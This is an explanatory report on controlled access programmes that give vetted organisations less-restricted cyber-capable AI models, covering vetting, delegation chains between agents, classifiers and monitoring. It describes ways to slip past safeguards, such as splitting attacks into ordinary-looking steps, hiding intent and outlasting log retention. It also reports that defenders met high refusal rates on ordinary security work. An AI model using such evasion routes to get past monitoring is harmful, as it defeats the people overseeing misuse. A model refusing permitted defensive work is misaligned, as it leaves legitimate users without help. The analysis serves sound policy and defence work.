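# Controlled access to powerful AI models for outside organisations, governments and companies acting for the state

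## What a controlled access programme is

A controlled access programme gives approved users an AI model, or one of its abilities, that its developer withholds from the public. Anthropic, a US AI company, began the best-known programme on 7 April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic decided against a general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had comparable tools.

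In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organisations for its own restricted models, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program, a standing scheme with three access levels that takes applications from security professionals generally.

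### Why the identity of the user matters

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something its developers never intended, such as crash a machine or take control of it. An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for using the flaw. A zero-day vulnerability is one the software's developers do not yet know about. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old zero-day vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It found another, 16 years old, in the video software FFmpeg, where automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers have since fixed both.

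An attacker would have searched for those flaws in much the same way. Finding flaws is therefore a dual-use capability, meaning it serves both protection and attack. Writing exploits is also dual-use. Penetration testers use exploits to break into a client's systems with the client's permission, because a successful break-in shows which flaws need repair first.

This is a problem for misuse classifiers, the usual safeguard on public models, which are separate programs that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's explanation of the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model it released to the public, sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as repairing known flaws. The difficult group is "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing and exploit development. Whether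 such work is legitimate depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and a classifier can't reliably determine either from the text of a request, because a bank's own testers and a thief can type the same sentence.

For a public model, Anthropic blocks both. It also sets a wide "safety margin", so a request must look clearly safe to get through, which also stops some harmless work. The classifiers are meant to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but to let it find many of those that they can, so the blocked area should shrink as other models improve. In a controlled access programme, the provider, meaning the company that develops the model and normally runs it, checks who the user is and what the work is for, and then relaxes the classifiers for that user. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives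 the classifiers' lack of this information as the reason for keeping two sets of rules: conservative blocking for everyone, and "reduced blocking classifiers" for professionals who qualify.

### From structured access to differential access

Whether a provider can enforce such conditions depends on where the model runs. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the provider and retrain it to remove the safeguards. Under hosted access, the weights stay on servers belonging to the provider or its cloud partner. Users send requests over a network, and the provider can log those requests and end a user's access.

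*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) built a general theory of release on the difference between letting people use a model and giving them its weights. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thought that AI developers were asking too narrow a question when they debated which models and code to publish. A file of weights is both information and a tool, and a developer can let others use the tool in limited ways without giving them the file.

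He argued that publishing only part of the information works badly for dual-use technology, because no amount of knowledge permits only the good uses. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. The researchers worried about its offensive answers, so they released it without the final piece of code, which produces the text. Users could get no text from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the complete chatbot. Publishers also cannot take information back, and recipients can pass it on.

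Shevlane argues that structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be built into the software or applied through procedures. For example, a developer who wants to prevent the model from being used for medical diagnosis can remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and reject those who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls. The developer keeps the weights and training code secret, protects its servers against theft, and caps the number of queries, because a user who collects enough of the model's answers can train an imitation on them. Shevlane thought these controls were possible in principle for software on the user's own machine, but "an uphill struggle" because the developer cannot monitor what happens there.

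His early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users over the internet. He excluded its predecessor, GPT-2, because anyone could modify the versions OpenAI had published, which it released in stages in 2019, smaller versions first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the GPT-2 release as the precedent for the programmes of 2026. Both readings are defensible, because developers' caution about timing goes back to GPT-2, but they could monitor users and end their access only once they hosted the models themselves.

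Shevlane also addressed the criticism that structured access concentrates power in AI companies with something to sell. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on access, and that free distribution spreads power less than people assume, because it lets each user use a technology but gives them no say in how others use it. The second reply seems to me to excuse the first too readily if nobody outside the companies sets the rules, which was largely the case four years later.

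RUSI found that AI companies were still setting the terms of access ad hoc in 2026. It asked what published criteria they used and what recourse rejected applicants had.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applied the idea of structured access to cybersecurity. Structured access aims mainly to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. The 2025 report also considers who should have those abilities first. It proposes differential access, which means shaping access so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Its main argument is that refusing access can do harm. Attackers may get similar abilities from freely downloadable models, by theft, or by building their own, and if defenders have nothing comparable, the result is an "offensive overhang". The report sets out three approaches, with no sharp boundaries between them.

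| Approach | When to use it | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Modest abilities, such as those of models that anyone can already download | Basic login checks and light monitoring, with early access, funding or technical help to encourage defenders | Weak oversight; attackers can use the same tools |
| Manage access | Medium and higher risks, where a general ban would cost defenders a great deal | Identity checks, graded access levels, control over which abilities each user gets, and tracking of use | Heavy administration; badly drawn levels favour rich organisations |
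| Deny by default | The highest risks, such as a system that gives poorly resourced hackers the abilities of a state | Rigorous vetting, contractual security commitments and continuous monitoring of a select few | Most defenders go without, and are unprepared if a hostile state builds or steals an equivalent |

To choose among them, a developer first rates the model on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), which the report takes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area. The developer then assesses each candidate's maturity, meaning its ability to use the model securely, and its criticality, meaning how much the rest of society depends on it. A major maker of operating systems does well on both. A water utility may be critical but have almost no security staff, and in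 such cases the report favours equipping the suppliers that protect the utility. Under the most restrictive option, the developer keeps the model to itself and offers only a service, such as simulating an attack and reporting the weaknesses it exposes.

The scale measures skill, which the report uses as a stand-in for real-world risk because thorough studies of the threats did not yet exist. This is a considerable gap in a method for deciding whom to exclude. The categories also fit actual programmes loosely. Glasswing closely resembles one of the report's example schemes, a small coalition of major software makers and security firms, which the report classes as managed access. But the report reserves denial by default for, among other things, systems that find and exploit flaws too fast for the normal process of disclosure and repair. By June, Anthropic was describing verification, disclosure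 and patching as the new bottleneck. The three access levels of October are a clearer case of managed access.

### Three kinds of delegation

When a provider admits a user to a controlled access programme, it lets them use a model under a contract. The user may be a public body. For example, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced on 30 November that verified government security teams could use Claude Mythos 5.2. Admission does not include the right to test anyone's computers, which comes from the system's owner. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires in-house teams applying to run simulated attacks to confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance.

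A government can also decide or advise on who gets admitted without using the model itself. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company suspended every customer to comply. Two weeks later, the department cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Government influence can be gentler. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest access level together with the US government, and Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, provides for a voluntary government preview of certain models before other trusted partners receive them.

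Finally, a government can authorise a company to act for it, whether or not the work involves a restricted model. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (August 2026) lets vetted companies carry out cyber operations exclusively on the federal government's behalf and under its supervision. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) interprets the memorandum as giving these companies no authority of their own.

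A company could hold both a provider's permission and a government's mandate, and the two might conflict. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warns of a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because of the higher risk that they pass capabilities on or repurpose them.

### How authority passes along a chain

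Suppose a provider admits a security firm to its programme. The firm's administrator gives access to a contractor, who sets an AI agent to examine a client's software. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out a task in steps. The agent then hands parts of the job to other agents.

The provider knows most about the firm it approves, because it has checked the firm's legal identity and read a description of its work. After that, it relies on the firm. In Anthropic's programme, administrators of larger accounts assign access to particular roles or workspaces, while on the smaller Team plan every user gets access automatically. The provider can log requests, but the firm is better placed to know whether a contractor still works there or whether a client agreed to a test. Anthropic reduces its reliance on the firm by requiring separate approval for client work. In the managed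 services it approves, customers receive finished results and never prompt the model.

Providers can also find it harder to monitor users who reach a model through a cloud partner. Anthropic limited the programme on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, because Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

Agents make the later links harder to follow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that the first agent may summarise the task and give a second agent only part of it. The second may then call a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the person behind it. In the security firm example, the summary could omit the client's instruction to leave one server alone. *AI Identity* (2026) attributes the weakness to the standards. OAuth 2.0, a widely used way of granting one program limited access to another, handles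 a single handover well but fails to keep track of the chain when agents delegate to further agents. The paper also cites a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between their agents. That figure is for organisations in general, and admitted users of restricted models may do better.

These gaps weaken advocates' promise that controlled access makes every use traceable to an accountable party. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would seek this traceability by confining the most capable systems to hosted interfaces or structured agreements, with identity checks, logging and revocation. A provider that hosts its model still receives every request to the model, whichever agent sent it, and can trace the request to an account. But the provider may be unable to tell which person started the task or what the client had permitted.

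Proposed remedies are at an early stage. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that several designs converge on keeping a record of the whole chain, narrowing the authority at every handover, and tying it to one task. It describes this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a consensus. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds fixed stopping points, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human user for fresh authority. Under the second option, the contractor's agent would have to ask before it accessed a server that the client had not named.

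## Choosing and checking who gets in

At first, Anthropic picked the organisations whose software most needed protection and offered them its model, while OpenAI asked security professionals to apply and checked who they were. As of December 2026, both companies take applications and examine organisations more closely before granting the most permissive access, but their published rules still differ considerably.

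### Selecting by damage, selecting by identity

For Project Glasswing, Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code "could be catastrophic". It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The roughly 150 organisations it added in June came from more than 15 countries and from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Many were vendors whose code other organisations and governments rely on. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*.

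Selecting by damage gets a large benefit from few users, because one repair in a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic also required each new member to meet security requirements before receiving the model. It did not publish those requirements or explain in its announcement how it chose the figure of 100 million people. In the same announcement, it expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber abilities, far too many to pick by hand this way.

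OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside a new coding model (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was now putting less emphasis on restricting what the models could do and more on verifying the people who used them. An independent researcher with no important software of their own could now qualify.

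The contrast was never complete, because in May OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, only to defenders of critical infrastructure, a criterion close to Glasswing's. Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak and has two access levels, Blue and Red. When reviewing applications, OpenAI still considers how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, along with identity, risk and intended use.

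Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program at first offered a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models, while Glasswing members had access to Mythos. Since October the programme has covered all three model families at three access levels: Defense Access for everyday protective work, Red Team Access for simulated attacks, and Specialized Access for testing systems such as power grids. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members to Specialized Access. That level is an odd fit for them, because Anthropic tells most infrastructure operators in its guidance that they do not need it, and it chose many Glasswing members to scan and repair their own code. Anthropic's notice does not mention a new review of these members, so a Glasswing member may end up with more permissive access than a new applicant who does the same job.

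OpenAI's April figures were a plan, and neither company's current rules give a count of admitted users.

### Eligibility and identity

Anthropic and OpenAI now let individuals apply only for their lowest access level. At Anthropic, independent researchers, open-source software maintainers and bug bounty hunters (people who earn rewards for reporting flaws) can apply for Defense Access, while the higher levels are for organisations. OpenAI limits individuals to Daybreak Blue, although some hold Red as an exception. Its individual applicants must be at least 18, and Daybreak is not available in every region.

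An individual applying to Anthropic needs an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying must be an owner or administrator of its account. The approval covers only that account, so a company with several accounts needs a separate approval for each.

OpenAI has the identity firm Persona put organisations through a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate counterpart of a bank's identity check. OpenAI then runs internal checks of eligibility and suitability, according to its guide *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, which does not give the criteria. Daybreak Red has no public form, so an organisation has to ask its OpenAI account representative.

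Identity checks attach a real name to an account, which should deter some people from misusing it and helps investigators if someone does. They reveal little about the applicant's work or intentions.

### Proof that the work is authorised

Anthropic asks for the most evidence where the work most resembles an attack. Applicants for Defense Access describe their security work and accept the terms. Those for Red Team Access must also document a track record, and the documents depend on who is applying:

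| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| Security testing firm | One recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation, full membership of an international body of incident responders, or a recent public credit for reporting a flaw |
| Smaller firm without such a credential | A business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
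| Company's in-house team | Proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate; the team's name, lead and size; and evidence of its skill |
| Government team | The team's name, lead and size, and evidence of its skill |

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough. It also says that matching one of these descriptions does not guarantee approval. For Specialized Access, applicants must show they have authority to test critical systems and explain which tasks they cannot complete with Red Team Access. Anthropic does not list the documents it would accept as proof.

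Without the smaller firm's route, the credentials would favour established companies. But all this evidence concerns the past. A credit for reporting a flaw shows skill and one responsible act, and a redacted contract shows that one client once hired the firm. Neither shows whether a system's owner has agreed to next month's test, so Anthropic relies largely on what the organisation tells it.

OpenAI relies more openly on what applicants say about themselves. It may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity abilities and planned work, but it publishes no comparable list of documents. Under its rules, users may use Daybreak only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and they are responsible for staying within those limits. A commercial contract does not guarantee admission.

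### Security requirements

An attacker who takes over an admitted user's account gets that user's access without passing these checks. Both companies therefore require phishing-resistant login for some or all of their users. In phishing, an attacker lures someone to a fake login page and captures what they type. A hardware security key prevents this because it responds only to the genuine site and never sends out its secret key.

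OpenAI announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models would need stronger account protection from 1 June. Organisations could instead formally state that their staff logged in by a phishing-resistant method. OpenAI has since tightened the rule for individuals, who now need a physical key whose secret nobody can copy to another device. A passkey saved on a phone does not count, and existing users had until 1 October to get a physical key.

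Anthropic sets stricter requirements for higher levels of access. For Defense Access, organisations must attest that they use multi-factor login and replace their API keys, the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will need phishing-resistant login, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Red Team Access adds background checks, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access also requires single sign-on (one central login for all of an organisation's services) and malware protection on managed devices.

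Providers can confirm some of these requirements better than others. When an individual registers a hardware key, OpenAI checks signed information from the key about which model of key it is. Anthropic's software keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements. But neither method can confirm that an employer ran proper background checks, so a lone researcher has to prove something that a company with hundreds of staff may only have to state. OpenAI narrows this difference for GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted cyber model. Organisations need separate approval to use it, and OpenAI verifies their security setup first. By default, programs can send requests to the model only from approved network addresses.

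### Approval, refusal and renewal

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access. An organisation that fails to qualify for a higher level keeps any lower one it has earned, and can apply again after seven days.

OpenAI is less forthcoming with applicants it turns down. Its support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. In a thread on the company's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, OpenAI support told an applicant that the programme allowed neither retries nor appeals. According to the current help page, applicants can try again if the verification system offers another attempt.

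Users can also lose access because of OpenAI's own mistakes. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, the company removed access from the individual accounts affected, apologised, and told their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. One user wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that they had held approved access for more than a month, lost it through the fault, and then failed the new check. The complaint is unverified but consistent with the rules OpenAI describes.

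If a company explains a rejection in detail, a hostile applicant can learn which document failed and bring a better forgery next time. But with little explanation, an honest applicant cannot correct an error. A company could catch some of these errors by having a second reviewer look at disputed cases without disclosing the tests, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes such a review in its rules.

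Renewal is the least developed step. Neither the Cyber Verification Program nor Daybreak states how long an approval lasts. OpenAI may withdraw approval from an individual who removes their hardware key, and that person must then repeat the identity check. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies. A testing firm could still change owners, or an approved team could lose its experienced members, without triggering either rule.

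A fixed term for access would prompt a new review when it expires, and Anthropic already sets one in biology. Its Life Sciences Verification Program grants access for 365 days as standard and about 182 days in a high-risk category, according to *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026).

The table sets out what the two companies have made public about each step in the cyber programmes.

| Step | Project Glasswing, as announced in April and June | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak |
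|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | A general criterion, the damage an attack could do | Rules for each access level | Rules for Blue; Red by enquiry |
| Identity | No details | List of documents | Outline of the checks |
| Authorised work | No details | Detailed evidence for Red Team Access, less for the other levels | General rule and possible questions, but no list of evidence |
| Security | Requirements exist, but no details | List for each access level | Detailed for individuals, partial for organisations |
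| Decision | No procedure | Target times for two levels; new application after seven days | General factors, but not the internal suitability criteria |
| Renewal | No term | No term | No term |

### Life-science programmes

The companies vet life scientists separately. Approval for the Cyber Verification Program relaxes only Anthropic's cyber safeguards, so a security firm gets no additional help with biology. In August 2026 Anthropic was working with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models for life-science research and had enrolled the first participants, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Other researchers in biology and chemistry had to use its less capable Opus models. Vetted life scientists can now apply for Anthropic's newest restricted model through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

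OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other signs of good governance. The program is narrower than Daybreak, which admits individuals. This difference makes some sense, because a security researcher can do useful work alone on a laptop, while much biological research happens in laboratories that already have safety procedures a provider can ask about.

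### The authorization gap

Organisations that a provider admits may still not use the model. Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, studied this problem in programmes that offer AI to academics. In September 2026 she collected 15 programmes and kept the ten that offered advanced models or computing for AI, were open to academic or nonprofit researchers, published their terms, and were accepting applications or had a future round. AI companies ran six of the ten. Each programme's public terms were then classified in two separate passes, both with the help of AI models.

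Lavinda expected many hidden conditions on admission but found only three across the ten programmes, nine of which stated who could apply. The terms gave much less detail about what happened after admission. Six programmes did not state how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of use or results. In eight or nine, depending on the classification pass, the terms did not clearly show that recipients could go from the award to the intended research without further action by the institution. This count is the weakest because the two passes gave the same classification for only five programmes, and it includes cases that were merely unclear.

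She uses the term "authorization gap" for the missing stage between a provider giving a researcher access and the researcher's institution authorising the work. The provider controls the account while the institution decides what its staff may do with it, and neither can see the whole process by counting awards.

In her own case, she had received a workspace with 25 places for a research team at a US university. Under the university's policy, staff were to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether her students could use the workspace with public data under supervision, and received an automated ticket. Eighteen days later she had no substantive answer, and she still had none when she published. The provider could count the workspace as awarded, although the university had not cleared her team to use it. This is one participant's account,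 so it can show how the gap between award and use arises but not how common it is.

Most of the ten programmes offer credits or seats rather than access to withheld abilities, so the evidence applies only indirectly to controlled access. The cyber programmes have a similar stage, though. OpenAI leaves Daybreak switched off until an administrator enables it, and users on Anthropic's larger accounts have no access until an administrator assigns it. Customers who reach Anthropic's models through a cloud partner wait about five business days longer for Mythos. A hospital's security team could pass all of the provider's checks and then wait weeks for the hospital's own lawyers.

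The number of organisations admitted is therefore a poor measure of how many defenders a programme equips. Lavinda recommends that programmes also report the share of awards that lead to real use, how long this takes, and whether the work is still going after a fixed period, such as 90 days.

### How much vetting can achieve

Neither company's rules give an error rate for its vetting, so the figures in the following two examples are illustrative.

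Suppose 10,000 people apply and 20 of them are hostile. The provider's vetting rejects 90% of the hostile applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones:

- hostile applicants admitted: 20 × 10% = 2
- honest applicants refused: 9,980 × 5% = 499

Vetting reduced the proportion of hostile people from one in 500 applicants to about one in 4,700 admitted users. But only 18 of the 517 people refused were hostile, so more than 96% of refusals were mistakes. Honest applicants so outnumber hostile ones that even a small error rate among them produces many mistaken refusals.

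Stricter vetting soon turns away many more honest applicants. If the provider caught 95% of hostile applicants but refused 10% of honest ones, it would admit one hostile user instead of two, and turn away another 499 honest people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm one hostile user could do. This is a good argument for several access levels, with quick checks for ordinary defensive work and strict ones for the most dangerous abilities.

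Letting refused applicants try again also admits more hostile users. If everyone refused under the original rates applies once more, and the second check is independent of the first, the number of honest people shut out falls from 499 to about 25, while the number of hostile users admitted rises from two to about four. In practice the checks would not be independent, since an applicant missing a certificate would fail both times for the same reason, and a hostile applicant might learn from the first attempt.

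The second example concerns people who never applied at all. Suppose a provider vets 200 organisations, each of which gives access to 50 staff, and each person has a 0.1% chance per year of compromise, whether because someone steals their account or because they misuse it themselves:

- people with access: 200 × 50 = 10,000
- expected compromises per year: 10,000 × 0.1% = 10

If the risks are independent, each organisation has only about a 5% chance of a compromise in a given year and could reasonably consider itself safe, but at least one compromise across the programme is almost certain. Better vetting of the 200 organisations would help only if it led them to choose or protect their staff better. Halving the number of users would cut the expected compromises from ten to five, while login rules that reduced each user's yearly risk to 0.02% would alone cut them to two.

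Anthropic's limits on user numbers make sense given this risk. It allows up to 75 approved users per organisation with Red Team Access and up to 25 with Specialized Access. Administrators can add users without a new application, but only from the team named in the original one, and the employer is responsible for the background checks. Defense Access has no default limit. At the same assumed risk, a company that gave it to 1,000 employees could expect one compromise a year on its own.

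Vetting an organisation can therefore establish that it legally exists, that it has done genuine security work, and that someone with authority over its account has accepted the provider's terms. This makes it harder for an impostor to get in and gives the provider someone to contact when a request looks wrong. The provider still depends on the organisation to choose trustworthy staff, protect their accounts, and get the system owner's permission before each test. Vetting also describes the organisation only on the day of the review, so if access has no renewal date, the provider may be relying on facts that are years old.

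## What admitted users can do and how they are monitored

A misuse classifier outside a hosted model may block a request, or the model itself may refuse because its developer trained it to. A provider can therefore unlock an ability for admitted users by relaxing the classifiers or by training a version of the model that refuses less. Classifiers alone separate Anthropic's public product, Fable, from its restricted one, Mythos, while OpenAI uses both methods.

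### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and launched Claude Mythos 5 (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). Both use the same base model (The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), but Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity, and only a small group of partners could use it. When Fable 5's classifiers detect cyber work, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's system card for the two models reported that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and far worse than Mythos 5.

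Shortly before this release, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. It said the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. Anthropic may have been able to release Fable 5 so soon afterwards because it gave the model's classifiers a wide safety margin, at the expense of some precision.

The current pair are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic calls "the same underlying model". They differ little outside the restricted fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

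Under this arrangement, the provider can easily grant or withdraw access by changing which safeguards apply to an account. The arrangement also means that a member of the public who defeated Fable's cyber classifiers would be using the model that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations.

### A version trained to refuse less

In May 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-5.5 model at three access levels. It relaxed the classifiers at the middle level and provided a separately trained version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, at the highest. The table follows OpenAI's description and published examples.

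| Access in May 2026 | Intended work | What is allowed | What stays blocked | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | General office and programming work | Defensive help, such as scanners and advice on repairs | In OpenAI's example, a working exploit for a published flaw | None listed |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and testing repairs | Exploits that show whether a repair works, in an authorised test environment | Credential theft, hiding from detection, keeping a foothold in a system, deploying malware, attacking third parties; in the example, also a test on a live system | Vetting and approval |
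| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks | Attack tests on live systems, with permission | The same malicious activities | Stronger verification, account-level controls, misuse monitoring, limits on approved use |

OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests. The first was for a demonstration exploit for an already public flaw. Default GPT-5.5 declined and suggested defensive alternatives, while GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The second was to run the exploit against a named live system. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to help check the user's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the test and confirmed on a local machine that it worked.

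The second request named a target but included no evidence that the user had permission to attack it. The ban on attacking third parties therefore depends heavily on checks outside the conversation. OpenAI listed "approved-use scoping" among these checks, but did not explain how it would verify that a user had permission to attack a particular target.

OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it opened to vetted users in May, mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. The public GPT-5.5 was already close to Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, on at least one measure. In the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 completed the whole sequence in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three (The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*).

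By August, defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI had by then built an internal test of how often its models complete advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results:

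| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Relaxing the safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol raised the completion rate for these requests by half a percentage point, because the model itself refused nearly everything the safeguards let through. Almost all of the overall increase came from retraining. The test consists of the most attack-like tasks, which Daybreak Blue is not meant for, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with ordinary work such as investigating a break-in. A 95% completion rate also doesn't show that the model can distinguish an authorised request from a criminal one.

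Besides making GPT-5.6-Cyber more permissive, OpenAI trained it to be better at finding zero-day vulnerabilities and developing exploits. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI thinks this is because the model's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. OpenAI rated both models "High" for cyber risk, one level below "Critical".

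### The current access levels

Anthropic and OpenAI now divide access as follows, according to Anthropic's guide to its Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak.

| Access level | Models | Work it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | The same | Authorised penetration testing; developing exploits and attack tools |
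| Anthropic, Specialized Access | The same | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Some general models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reviewing code, responding to attacks, analysing malware, testing repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | The Blue models, newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research |

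Anthropic offers the same models at every level and changes only the safeguards. At OpenAI, the level also determines which models a user can unlock. Daybreak Blue users get the same safeguards as the general public on GPT-6.2 Astra, so approval reduces refusals for them only on somewhat older models. OpenAI says it is working on extending Blue to Astra. Only customers who already have GPT-5.5-Cyber can use it, and OpenAI will remove it from its programming interface in February 2027.

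OpenAI's descriptions of Blue are hard to reconcile. In August it wrote that Blue "removes" the safeguards outside the model, but in its current overview it says most existing safeguards still apply. Applicants can expect fewer refusals, but still some filtering.

At all three levels, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also forbids any request with "stated malicious intent", but an attacker can get around this rule by not stating their intent. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block permitted work by mistake.

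### What providers record and review

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts to its Mythos-class models, and the models' answers, for 30 days by default. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule to public Fable models as well as restricted Mythos ones. Anthropic says it keeps this data because some attacks are only visible across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Larger operations, such as espionage or data theft for extortion, can consist of steps that each look ordinary.

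Automated systems search the stored traffic for such patterns. Anthropic's staff cannot read it by default, but if the systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. A log they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If an attacker worked slowly enough, the record of the early steps could therefore be deleted before the attack was finished, as long as the systems had flagged none of them.

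Retention also helps catch people who have stolen an admitted user's account. Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's account or key against that customer, and it caught several of them only by looking across many requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security researcher's commentary on the company's risk assessment.

OpenAI publishes less about how it monitors Daybreak. In August it listed monitoring among its existing controls and promised improvements within weeks. Its current overview does not give a retention period or identify who reviews alerts.

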